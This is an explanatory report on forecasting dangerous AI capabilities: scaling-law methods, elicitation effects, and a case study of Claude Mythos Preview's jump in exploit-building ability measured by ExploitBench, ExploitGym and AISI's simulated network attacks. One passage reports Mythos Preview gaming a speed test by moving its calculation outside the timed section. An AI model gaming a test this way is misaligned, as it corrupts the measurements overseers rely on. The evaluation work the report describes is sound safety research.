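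In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made the test easier by giving models hints, instead of training them for it. Some hints showed the first part of a worked solution, and others showed the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model influenced each word of the answer. Small models that scored close to zero without help began to succeed, and their scores rose smoothly as they were given more help.

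The forecast depends on an exchange rate between help and compute. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the sum

β₁ × (log of compute) + β₂ × (amount of help) + β₃,

so that a given amount of help was worth a given increase in compute. Suppose that seeing half the solution is worth a hundredfold increase. If a small model solves 20% of the problems with half the solution in front of it, a model with a hundred times more compute should solve about 20% unaided. To make a real forecast, the researchers fitted the curve to small models at every level of help, then set the help to zero and the compute to that of the large model.

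One test used a family of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Without hints, scores on GSM8K stayed near zero until about 10²² operations, and the largest model got 26% of the problems right. With data only from models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, the hinted forecast came within 3 percentage points, while a standard forecast missed by 13. Across several model families and three sets of hard questions, the hinted forecast had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method.

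This method is the most direct answer so far to the problem of near-zero scores, but it requires either a worked solution or a model that is already better at the task. Testers can write solutions for a practice hacking target because they built it. They would have more trouble with an attack that no expert knows how to carry out, and they cannot write solutions for an ability nobody has listed. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on maths problems and exam questions, and suggested long tasks with many actions for later work.

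Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also used expert solutions, but only had the model read them. At each point in a solution, they measured the probability the model gave to the expert's next token, how uncertain its prediction was, and whether the expert's token was among its top few predictions. The idea is that a model may give high probability to the crucial steps of a solution before it can produce the whole solution.

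The researchers built 80 proxy metrics from these measurements and used tasks with known scores to learn how to combine them. They then predicted how 18 models would rank on tasks they had held back. The rank correlation with the models' true order was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 when using loss on ordinary web text. In a separate experiment, they predicted accuracy later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with roughly half the error of other methods.

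The ranking result has limited use for safety because a correct ranking does not show whether the best model has crossed a capability threshold. The forecasts made during training are closer to what testers need, but they too can be made only after a model's training has begun.

### Learning from other developers' models

Training a family of small models is expensive, and outsiders rarely have access to those a company has trained. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 public models instead. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a few underlying measures of ability were enough to summarise each model. The researchers assumed that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities, then fitted curves to predict scores on harder tasks from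 the underlying measures.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" found that several supposedly sudden abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves. It also showed that GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks could be predicted from its scores on simpler tests. This helps testers replace an expensive test with cheap ones. It is less helpful before training, when the new model has no scores and the forecaster has to guess how efficient its training will be.

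The average score across models may also be the wrong thing to forecast, because the danger comes from the best performance a developer or attacker can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates an upper boundary for each level of compute, defined as the score that 98% of models would not exceed. The study used results from about 5,000 existing models and tested roughly 2,000 more, including many versions that other people had trained further. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary on a set of hard maths problems was 54%.

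They then checked whether a boundary fitted to models from one period still held for those released in the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. If the share falls from 98% to 96%, though, twice as many models exceed the boundary as the forecaster expected. On maths, the boundary kept rising, so the same compute yielded a higher score as time passed.

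Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only within the range of compute that both groups covered. Their results therefore show how stable the boundary is over time, but provide little evidence about a model larger than any before it. They also warned that a new kind of training could raise the boundary without any increase in compute.

### Why averages are easier to forecast than single abilities

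Forecasts are most accurate for averages across many tasks, partly because errors on different tasks cancel out. If forecasts for 50 tasks are each typically off by 10 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average will typically be off by about 10/√50, or 1.4 points. The errors cancel less if they have a common cause, such as unexpectedly good training data. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all the tasks, the forecast of the average will typically be off by about 7 points.

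Averages can also hide jumps. If 50 abilities each go from 0% to 100% in a single step, but at different model sizes, their average rises by only 2 points at a time and its graph looks almost smooth. Hu and colleagues describe this pattern in real models, where overall scores improve steadily while scores on individual tasks rise, level off or get worse. Even a single benchmark's score is an average over its questions, and OpenAI noted that performance on individual HumanEval problems sometimes fell as models grew.

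A threat, by contrast, may depend on one ability, or on the hardest step of a long attack, so errors that would be harmless in a benchmark forecast can matter a great deal. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will succeed at each step of the 32-step attack from the previous section 95% of the time. It would expect the model to complete 19% of attacks. If the true success rate per step is 98%, the model will complete 52%. The forecast for each step was wrong by only 3 points, which is less than the median error of the hinted method.

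Developers can reduce the problem by forecasting each step separately and planning for the upper end of the likely range. They will usually have less data for these forecasts than for forecasts of general benchmark scores, because realistic tests of dangerous abilities are expensive and small models fail most of them.

### When better algorithms outrun compute

A curve based on compute also assumes that the developer will keep using roughly the same methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.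 *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, relays Anthropic's clarification that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. Kaplan still regarded compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Kaplan's account does not invalidate a forecast like the one for GPT-4, where OpenAI trained the small models and the large one in the same way. It is a bigger problem for anyone who fits a curve to last year's models or knows only how much compute a company has used. In the invented coding example, a thousandfold increase in compute raised the pass rate from 10% to 32%. If better algorithms also made each operation ten times as productive, effective compute would rise ten-thousandfold and the formula would give 40%.

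Developers can try to correct for this by testing a new algorithm on small models and measuring how much compute it saves. But the saving may depend on scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the made-up example of a design that is only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer that tested it only in small runs would badly underestimate the large model's abilities. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, which would limit how far out of date their estimates become.

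Loss avoids part of the difficulty, because both more compute and better algorithms lower it. Kaplan called it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after its initial training. But it does not reflect what the model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives some of his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a forecast based on loss would have ranked those two in the wrong order.

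Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss misses advances made outside the initial training. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), he also listed its "detachment from actionable evaluations" as a weakness. Even with a perfect forecast of loss, testers would still have to work out whether the model could, say, break into a computer network.

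Some forecasters extend a trend over time instead of predicting from compute or loss. Changes in training method can make these forecasts inaccurate too. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI compared several curves by how well each predicted results not used to fit it. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, and attributed the change to reasoning models. Claude Mythos Preview also exceeded Anthropic's trend line.

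Loss itself has recently fallen faster than its earlier trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code. On the paper's scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A developer that kept testing at the same intervals would have seen about seven times as much change in loss between tests.

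## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump in hacking ability found before release

In early 2026 Anthropic trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was far better at hacking than any of its earlier models. Its testers discovered this before the public could use the model, and the company gave access only to selected organisations. The case bears on the argument against testing, which assumes that abilities arise suddenly and that they can cause harm before anyone discovers them.

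To hack a program, an attacker usually has to find a flaw, called a vulnerability, and then build an exploit, which turns the flaw into access or control. Many flaws never lead to a working exploit. The most serious exploits achieve "code execution", which lets attackers run code of their choice on the target.

### From training to a restricted release

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, Claude Mythos Preview first showed signs of very strong general abilities during training. Staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review. Anthropic's testers then found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

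The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March, when Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of all others in hacking ability and wrote that it wanted to understand the risks "even beyond what we learn in our own testing". A small group of customers was already trying the model.

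On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available, but it hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

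However, the tests may not have led Anthropic to cancel a launch. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone. It chose a restricted release after its own testing and "overwhelmingly clear" feedback from a small group of early users.

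Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 2 June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was giving access to about 150 more organisations.

### A by-product of better coding

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they had not explicitly trained the model for its hacking skills, which followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone. By contrast, Nolan noted that two months earlier OpenAI had described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities.

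Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account because the company keeps most details of its training private. But the account is plausible, since fixing a flaw and exploiting it involve much of the same work. If it is right, a developer cannot avoid dangerous abilities simply by leaving them out of its training goals.

Anthropic's own measurements showed an abrupt change. A month before the announcement, the company had written that Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model, was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded when it tried to build exploits by itself.

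The clearest comparison used the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147 but produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this experiment into a benchmark, and Carlini and colleagues reported that in 250 attempts Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control 29 more times. The target was the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without several defences that surround it in the real browser.

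That total is better evidence that Mythos Preview can exploit flaws reliably than that it can exploit many different ones. Anthropic found that nearly every success depended on the same two flaws, which the model repeatedly picked as the most promising. When the testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. It exploited four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

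In another internal test, Anthropic graded partial success. It ran its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and rated the worst crash they could cause in each, from level 1 (a basic crash) to level 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes at level 1, about 100 at level 2 and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, at least twice as many as Opus 4.6. It also reached level 5 on ten targets, all with the latest security fixes. This fits the earlier 32-step example, in which small gains at each step multiplied.

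### Why public benchmarks were too easy

Anthropic also ran the standard public tests. On 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, Mythos Preview solved every challenge in all ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions, it scored 83%, against 67% for Opus 4.6.

A perfect score on Cybench shows that a model is good, but not how good. Item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tests on one scale, makes the problem clear. In a simple version, a model of ability C taking a test of difficulty D has an expected score of

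1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D))).

A model 4 points above the test's difficulty should score 98.2%, and one 6 points above it should score 99.8%. On a test that matched the weaker model's ability, the same 2-point gain would raise the score from 50% to 88%. Errors in a test can also put its real ceiling below 100%. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspected that the best models had effectively reached the test's limit. Epoch AI used an updated score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which cuts its gap with Mythos Preview from 16 percentage points to 9.

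CyberGym was also a poor measure of exploit building, the skill that had changed most, because a model only has to make the faulty program crash to pass. The flaws were also already public, so a model's training data might have included descriptions of them.

Anthropic's testers therefore turned to flaws that nobody had discovered. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. This was strong evidence that the ability was real, but it didn't produce a score that other developers could compare with their own models' scores. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public benchmark for building exploits was hard enough to measure the model when Anthropic announced it. Two harder benchmarks appeared in May.

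### ExploitBench: how far each model gets

For the first of these, Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, collected 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. They gave each model the flawed code and the fix, and left V8's defences on, including a "sandbox", a barrier meant to stop a flaw in V8 from affecting anything outside a limited area of memory.

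The benchmark checks for 16 abilities in five tiers rather than giving a single pass or fail. Software checks the results using random values that change each time, so a model cannot pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt, and the researchers counted the best result.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
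|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Gained some control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Achieved code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest model in the comparison, by 37 to 27 in the second row and by 18 to 0 in the last. A benchmark that stopped at the second row would have missed the wider gap.

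In a second version of the test, the software prompted models that got stuck or gave up early. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 16 flaws this way. Across both versions, Cheng and colleagues counted 21 of the 41 flaws on which it succeeded. No other model succeeded on any flaw under the same conditions, though GPT-5.5 succeeded on one when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool.

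The models had the same number of turns, but an average run cost $204 with Mythos Preview and $51 with GPT-5.5. An attacker on a fixed budget could have made about four times as many attempts with GPT-5.5, though its results suggest that few would have succeeded.

### ExploitGym: a wider range of targets

The second benchmark, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), covers far more software. It contains 898 known vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each one, the model received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to turn it into an exploit that retrieved a secret string. An AI judge then checked whether the model had used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby.

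With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 15. Many of the tasks are impossible because their flaws cannot lead to code execution. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% of the flaws can. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the possible tasks.

The gap is smaller when OpenAI's models are included. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Mythos Preview solved roughly three times as many as GPT-5.4, so someone who followed the whole industry would have seen a smaller jump than the tenfold rise among Anthropic's models. On the Linux tasks, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview, with 22 successes to 12. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions that the other models lacked, and Anthropic ran the tests of both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

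When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with standard defences switched on, Mythos Preview solved 45, GPT-5.5 solved 21 and Opus 4.6 solved none. The defences stopped most of the exploits, but the difference between the two Claude models remained.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Both benchmarks tested one flaw at a time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network, to test whether a model could carry out a whole attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack's goal as stealing protected data from an internal database, and groups the 32 steps into nine milestones.

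AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

Three successes in only ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is a more stable measure, and on that measure Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 by a little over a third.

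The results also suggest that some steps were much harder than others. If every step depended on the one before and all were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. That could be bad luck, or a few hard steps may have stopped it repeatedly.

Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in this first round. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that the failure was weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial systems, because it had got stuck in an ordinary computer network before reaching them.

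Later results supported that caution. In May 2026 AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

According to Epoch AI, the newer version was the one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. AISI's first published results were therefore for a weaker model than the one those partners were already using. OpenAI's outside testers had faced the same problem with GPT-4 in 2023.

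In another respect, the simulations may have made the model look more dangerous than it was. The attacker started inside the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How far above the trend

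Anthropic measured the jump in the model's general ability as well as its hacking ability. For general ability, it adapted an index from the research group Epoch AI, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

The company plotted only those Claude models that had set a new high score, then picked a date at which the trend might have changed. It fitted one straight line to the scores before that date and another to those after it, and calculated

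slope ratio = (points gained per year after the break) / (points gained per year before it).

A ratio of 1 would mean the pace had not changed. Anthropic tried three dates and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3, so even by the lowest ratio, the pace of progress had nearly doubled.

The range is wide because Anthropic had little data. Few models had set new highs, and most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score uncertain. Anthropic calculated the ratio mainly to learn whether AI was speeding up AI research. It attributed the jump to specific advances by human researchers but kept the details secret. The ratio also describes a finished model, so it is not a forecast, and it does not separate hacking from other abilities.

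Epoch AI later built a separate index from about 15 hacking benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. These figures mostly reflect skill at building exploits.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. In curl, a widely used program that its developers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

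AISI also tracked the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is growth of 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend, but AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

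AISI also could not tell how far they exceeded it. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI had limited how much text it could process. Without that limit, success rates were so high that the calculation no longer worked.

### What testing caught and what it missed

Defenders of testing can point out that it worked in this case. Hacking was already on the list of dangers, so Anthropic had tests ready when the model improved. In the terms of the first section, this was a jump in level, not an unlisted ability. The company did not need to predict the jump, because it learned enough to restrict access in the six weeks between the start of internal use and the announcement.

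Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits and single level-3 crash were also early warnings, like GPT-3's 8% score on addition. GPT-5.4's 54 successes on ExploitGym look like another intermediate point, but the benchmark came out too late for anyone to use it as a warning.

Critics can reply that the warnings did not show how large the next step would be. The trends that testers were following pointed to a smaller one, so a margin based on them would have been too narrow. Anthropic's decision to withhold the model also did not come from a limit set in advance. The company stated that its scaling policy, its written rules for managing catastrophic risk, did not require the decision. Another company with the same test results could have released the model without breaking a similar policy.

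The tests also left the model's upper limit unknown. In AISI's simulations, scores were still rising when attempts reached the text limit. When Wang and colleagues extended ExploitGym's time limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 stopped improving within the first half hour, but Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits. The system card reported that an early version had failed to complete an outside tester's simulated attack on industrial equipment, and treated this as a bound on the size of the improvement. But by May a newer version had completed AISI's simulation of such an attack.

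Whether the discovery came in time depends on what counts as release. The hundreds of millions of people who might have used a public model never had access to this one. But Anthropic's staff did, and the company later admitted that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first let employees use them. Some outside customers also had access before the announcement.

The restriction gave defenders some time, but perhaps not much. In April Graham expected other companies to match the model within 6 to 18 months. By mid-May OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 publicly available, and it finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. The stronger April version was still ahead. GPT-5.5's public release also depended on safeguards. Wang and colleagues found that with OpenAI's standard filters on, the model made no progress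 towards an exploit on any ExploitGym task.

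## The same model scoring higher with better elicitation

Some of the rise in Mythos Preview's scores by May 2026 probably came from the newer version of the model. But scores can also rise without any change to the model, because better elicitation brings out abilities that earlier tests missed. A test score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and later scores can be much higher.

### One sentence added to a prompt

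The best-known early example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is prompted to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI already offered to customers. The model solved 17.7% of the problems in MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. When the researchers added the sentence "Let's think step by step", it solved 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems, its score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

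The added sentence contained no information about arithmetic. A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so a model that writes out its intermediate results can use them in later steps.

Eight worked examples in the prompt, each showing its reasoning, raised the same model's scores further, to 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. Google's PaLM went from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K with the added sentence. It reached 70.1% when it also solved each problem several times and its most common answer was scored. A tester who only asked PaLM for the answer would have measured less than a fifth of that final score.

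Kojima and colleagues found that the method brought no real improvement on two tests of common sense. On one of them, StrategyQA, the wording of the request for a final answer mattered more than the reasoning. Without any reasoning, the model scored 12.7% with one wording and 54.3% with another.

### A new scaffold and an old bug

Developers now put far more effort into elicitation. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for its February 2026 release, it gave the model tools, studied the model's failures, rewrote the prompts to address them, and tried techniques such as external memory.

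In one test, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs a heavy calculation on an AI chip. Anthropic equated a 200-fold speed-up with about 8 hours of work by a human expert, and a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours.

| Model | Scaffold | Best speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427-fold |
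| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | 399-fold |

With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 fell just short of the 8-hour mark and did worse than the model it replaced. With the experimental scaffold, it far exceeded the 40-hour mark and beat Mythos Preview's later score with the standard one. These are best results on a single task, so luck may explain part of the differences, but a tester with only the standard scaffold could easily have concluded that Opus 4.6 was no better at this work than its predecessor.

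Anthropic took the result as a sign that its tools were limiting the model's performance. It wrote that it was now unclear how far the model was from the company's threshold for automated AI research.

Some elicitation failures are plain mistakes. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered that a bug in its testing software had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take into account at once), though some of them could handle a million. Anthropic reran the affected tests on Opus 4.6 and found that its earlier conclusions still held. But it had already released Opus 4.6 by then, and users could give the model five times as much context as the tests had allowed.

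Scores can also be too high because a model may cheat, so a score is a lower bound on ability only if the model succeeded legitimately. In one test of how fast a program ran, Mythos Preview moved the calculation outside the part that the test timed. Anthropic excluded such attempts and had people check the top scores.

### Larger token budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on each attempt, which keeps costs down and makes results easier to compare. Until late 2025 this limit made little difference to hacking tests, because most models got stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the testing company Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used software that condensed the model's earlier work so that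 it did not run out of context. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. If the trend were this regular, a tester could use results at 2 million and 4 million tokens to predict success rates at larger budgets. Real curves are noisier and eventually flatten, and AISI is still working on ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

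An attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which attackers could easily afford. Testing costs more because it takes several attempts at many tasks, but five attempts at each of 71 tasks would still cost only about $3,550 at the average price.

AISI's broader follow-up study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models larger budgets on tests in several fields. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased beyond the top of its usual range.

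| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced maths | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
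| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

Attackers often get feedback automatically, because they can see whether an exploit has worked. On AISI's set of 71 hacking challenges, the scores of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. Feedback also helped on Humanity's Last Exam, where letting models answer repeatedly raised the score by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not.

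On the simulated attack The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. The newer version levelled off before the limit, after completing most of the steps. This plateau is better evidence of a ceiling than a rising curve would be, but it applies only to one scaffold and one set of tools.

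A fixed token budget also distorts comparisons between models. In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the number of tokens needed for a hacking or software task rises with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take a human 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens.

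AISI then recalculated the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the trend among models from the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had used the smaller budget for its earlier estimate that task length was doubling every 4.7 months. A developer that relied on that estimate to schedule its tests might have spaced them too far apart.

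### Compute-equivalent gain

Testers can't know which prompt or scaffold someone will invent next year, but they can look at how much such inventions have helped in the past. The difficulty is comparing them, since 10 extra points on a maths test may not mean the same as 10 extra points on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. They calculated it in four steps:

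1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the same model's score with the new technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the technique would reach that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model by more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters did. Google had trained both models on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about 9 times (540/62) as much training compute. The improvement from prompting was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of at least about 9.

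Most of the techniques examined had gains above 5, and several were above 20. Techniques that needed fine-tuning usually added less than 1% to the original cost of training. Some cost nothing extra to use, while others made each answer 100 or more times as expensive. The gains also varied widely between tasks. A small model that could use tools, including a calculator and a search engine, outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts and maths, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. Access to a translation tool did not noticeably improve the small model's translations.

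These are rough estimates, and many are probably too high. Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results, which tend to feature the tests where a technique does best. Google had also trained its largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful and the technique look more useful. When Davidson's team repeated the chain-of-thought calculation with more recent models, the gains were smaller. The method fails when no model can do the task without a scaffold, because then no amount of training compute matches the improvement. This seriously limits its use in dangerous-capability evaluations, since a model can't attack a network without tools.

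### Turning the gain into a safety margin

Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers test with the best techniques available and leave a safety margin for later ones. They did not calculate how wide the margin should be, but a developer that knew how its model's scores rose with compute could.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer considers a model dangerous if it succeeds at a hacking test 50% of the time. Its previous model succeeded 5% of the time, and its latest, trained with ten times as much compute, succeeds 20% of the time. The developer converts each success rate p into log-odds,

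ln(p / (1 − p)),

because a typical S-shaped curve of success against compute becomes a straight line on this scale. The log-odds rose from −2.944 to −1.386, or by about 1.56 for a tenfold increase in compute.

The developer then assumes that better prompts and scaffolds with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 will appear before its next test. A factor of 5 is 0.70 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the log-odds rise by 0.70 × 1.56, or 1.09. The latest model would then succeed 43% of the time, just below the danger level. With a gain of 20, it would succeed 65% of the time.

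Working backwards from 50% gives the success rate at which the developer should act.

| Gain expected before the next test | Act when success reaches | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 points |
| 5-fold | 25% | 25 points |
| 20-fold | 12% | 38 points |
| 100-fold | 4% | 46 points |

The model that scored 20% would be safe to release under the second row but not under the third. Both gains are within the range that Davidson and colleagues found, so the decision depends heavily on the size of the gain, which nobody knows well.

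The same calculation can cover the developer's next model. If that model will have four times the effective compute, and better elicitation is equivalent to another fivefold increase, the combined increase is twentyfold and the developer should act at 12%. This is the condition e + j ≤ D − T from the first section, with each term measured in the logarithm of compute, so e = log 5 and j = log 4.

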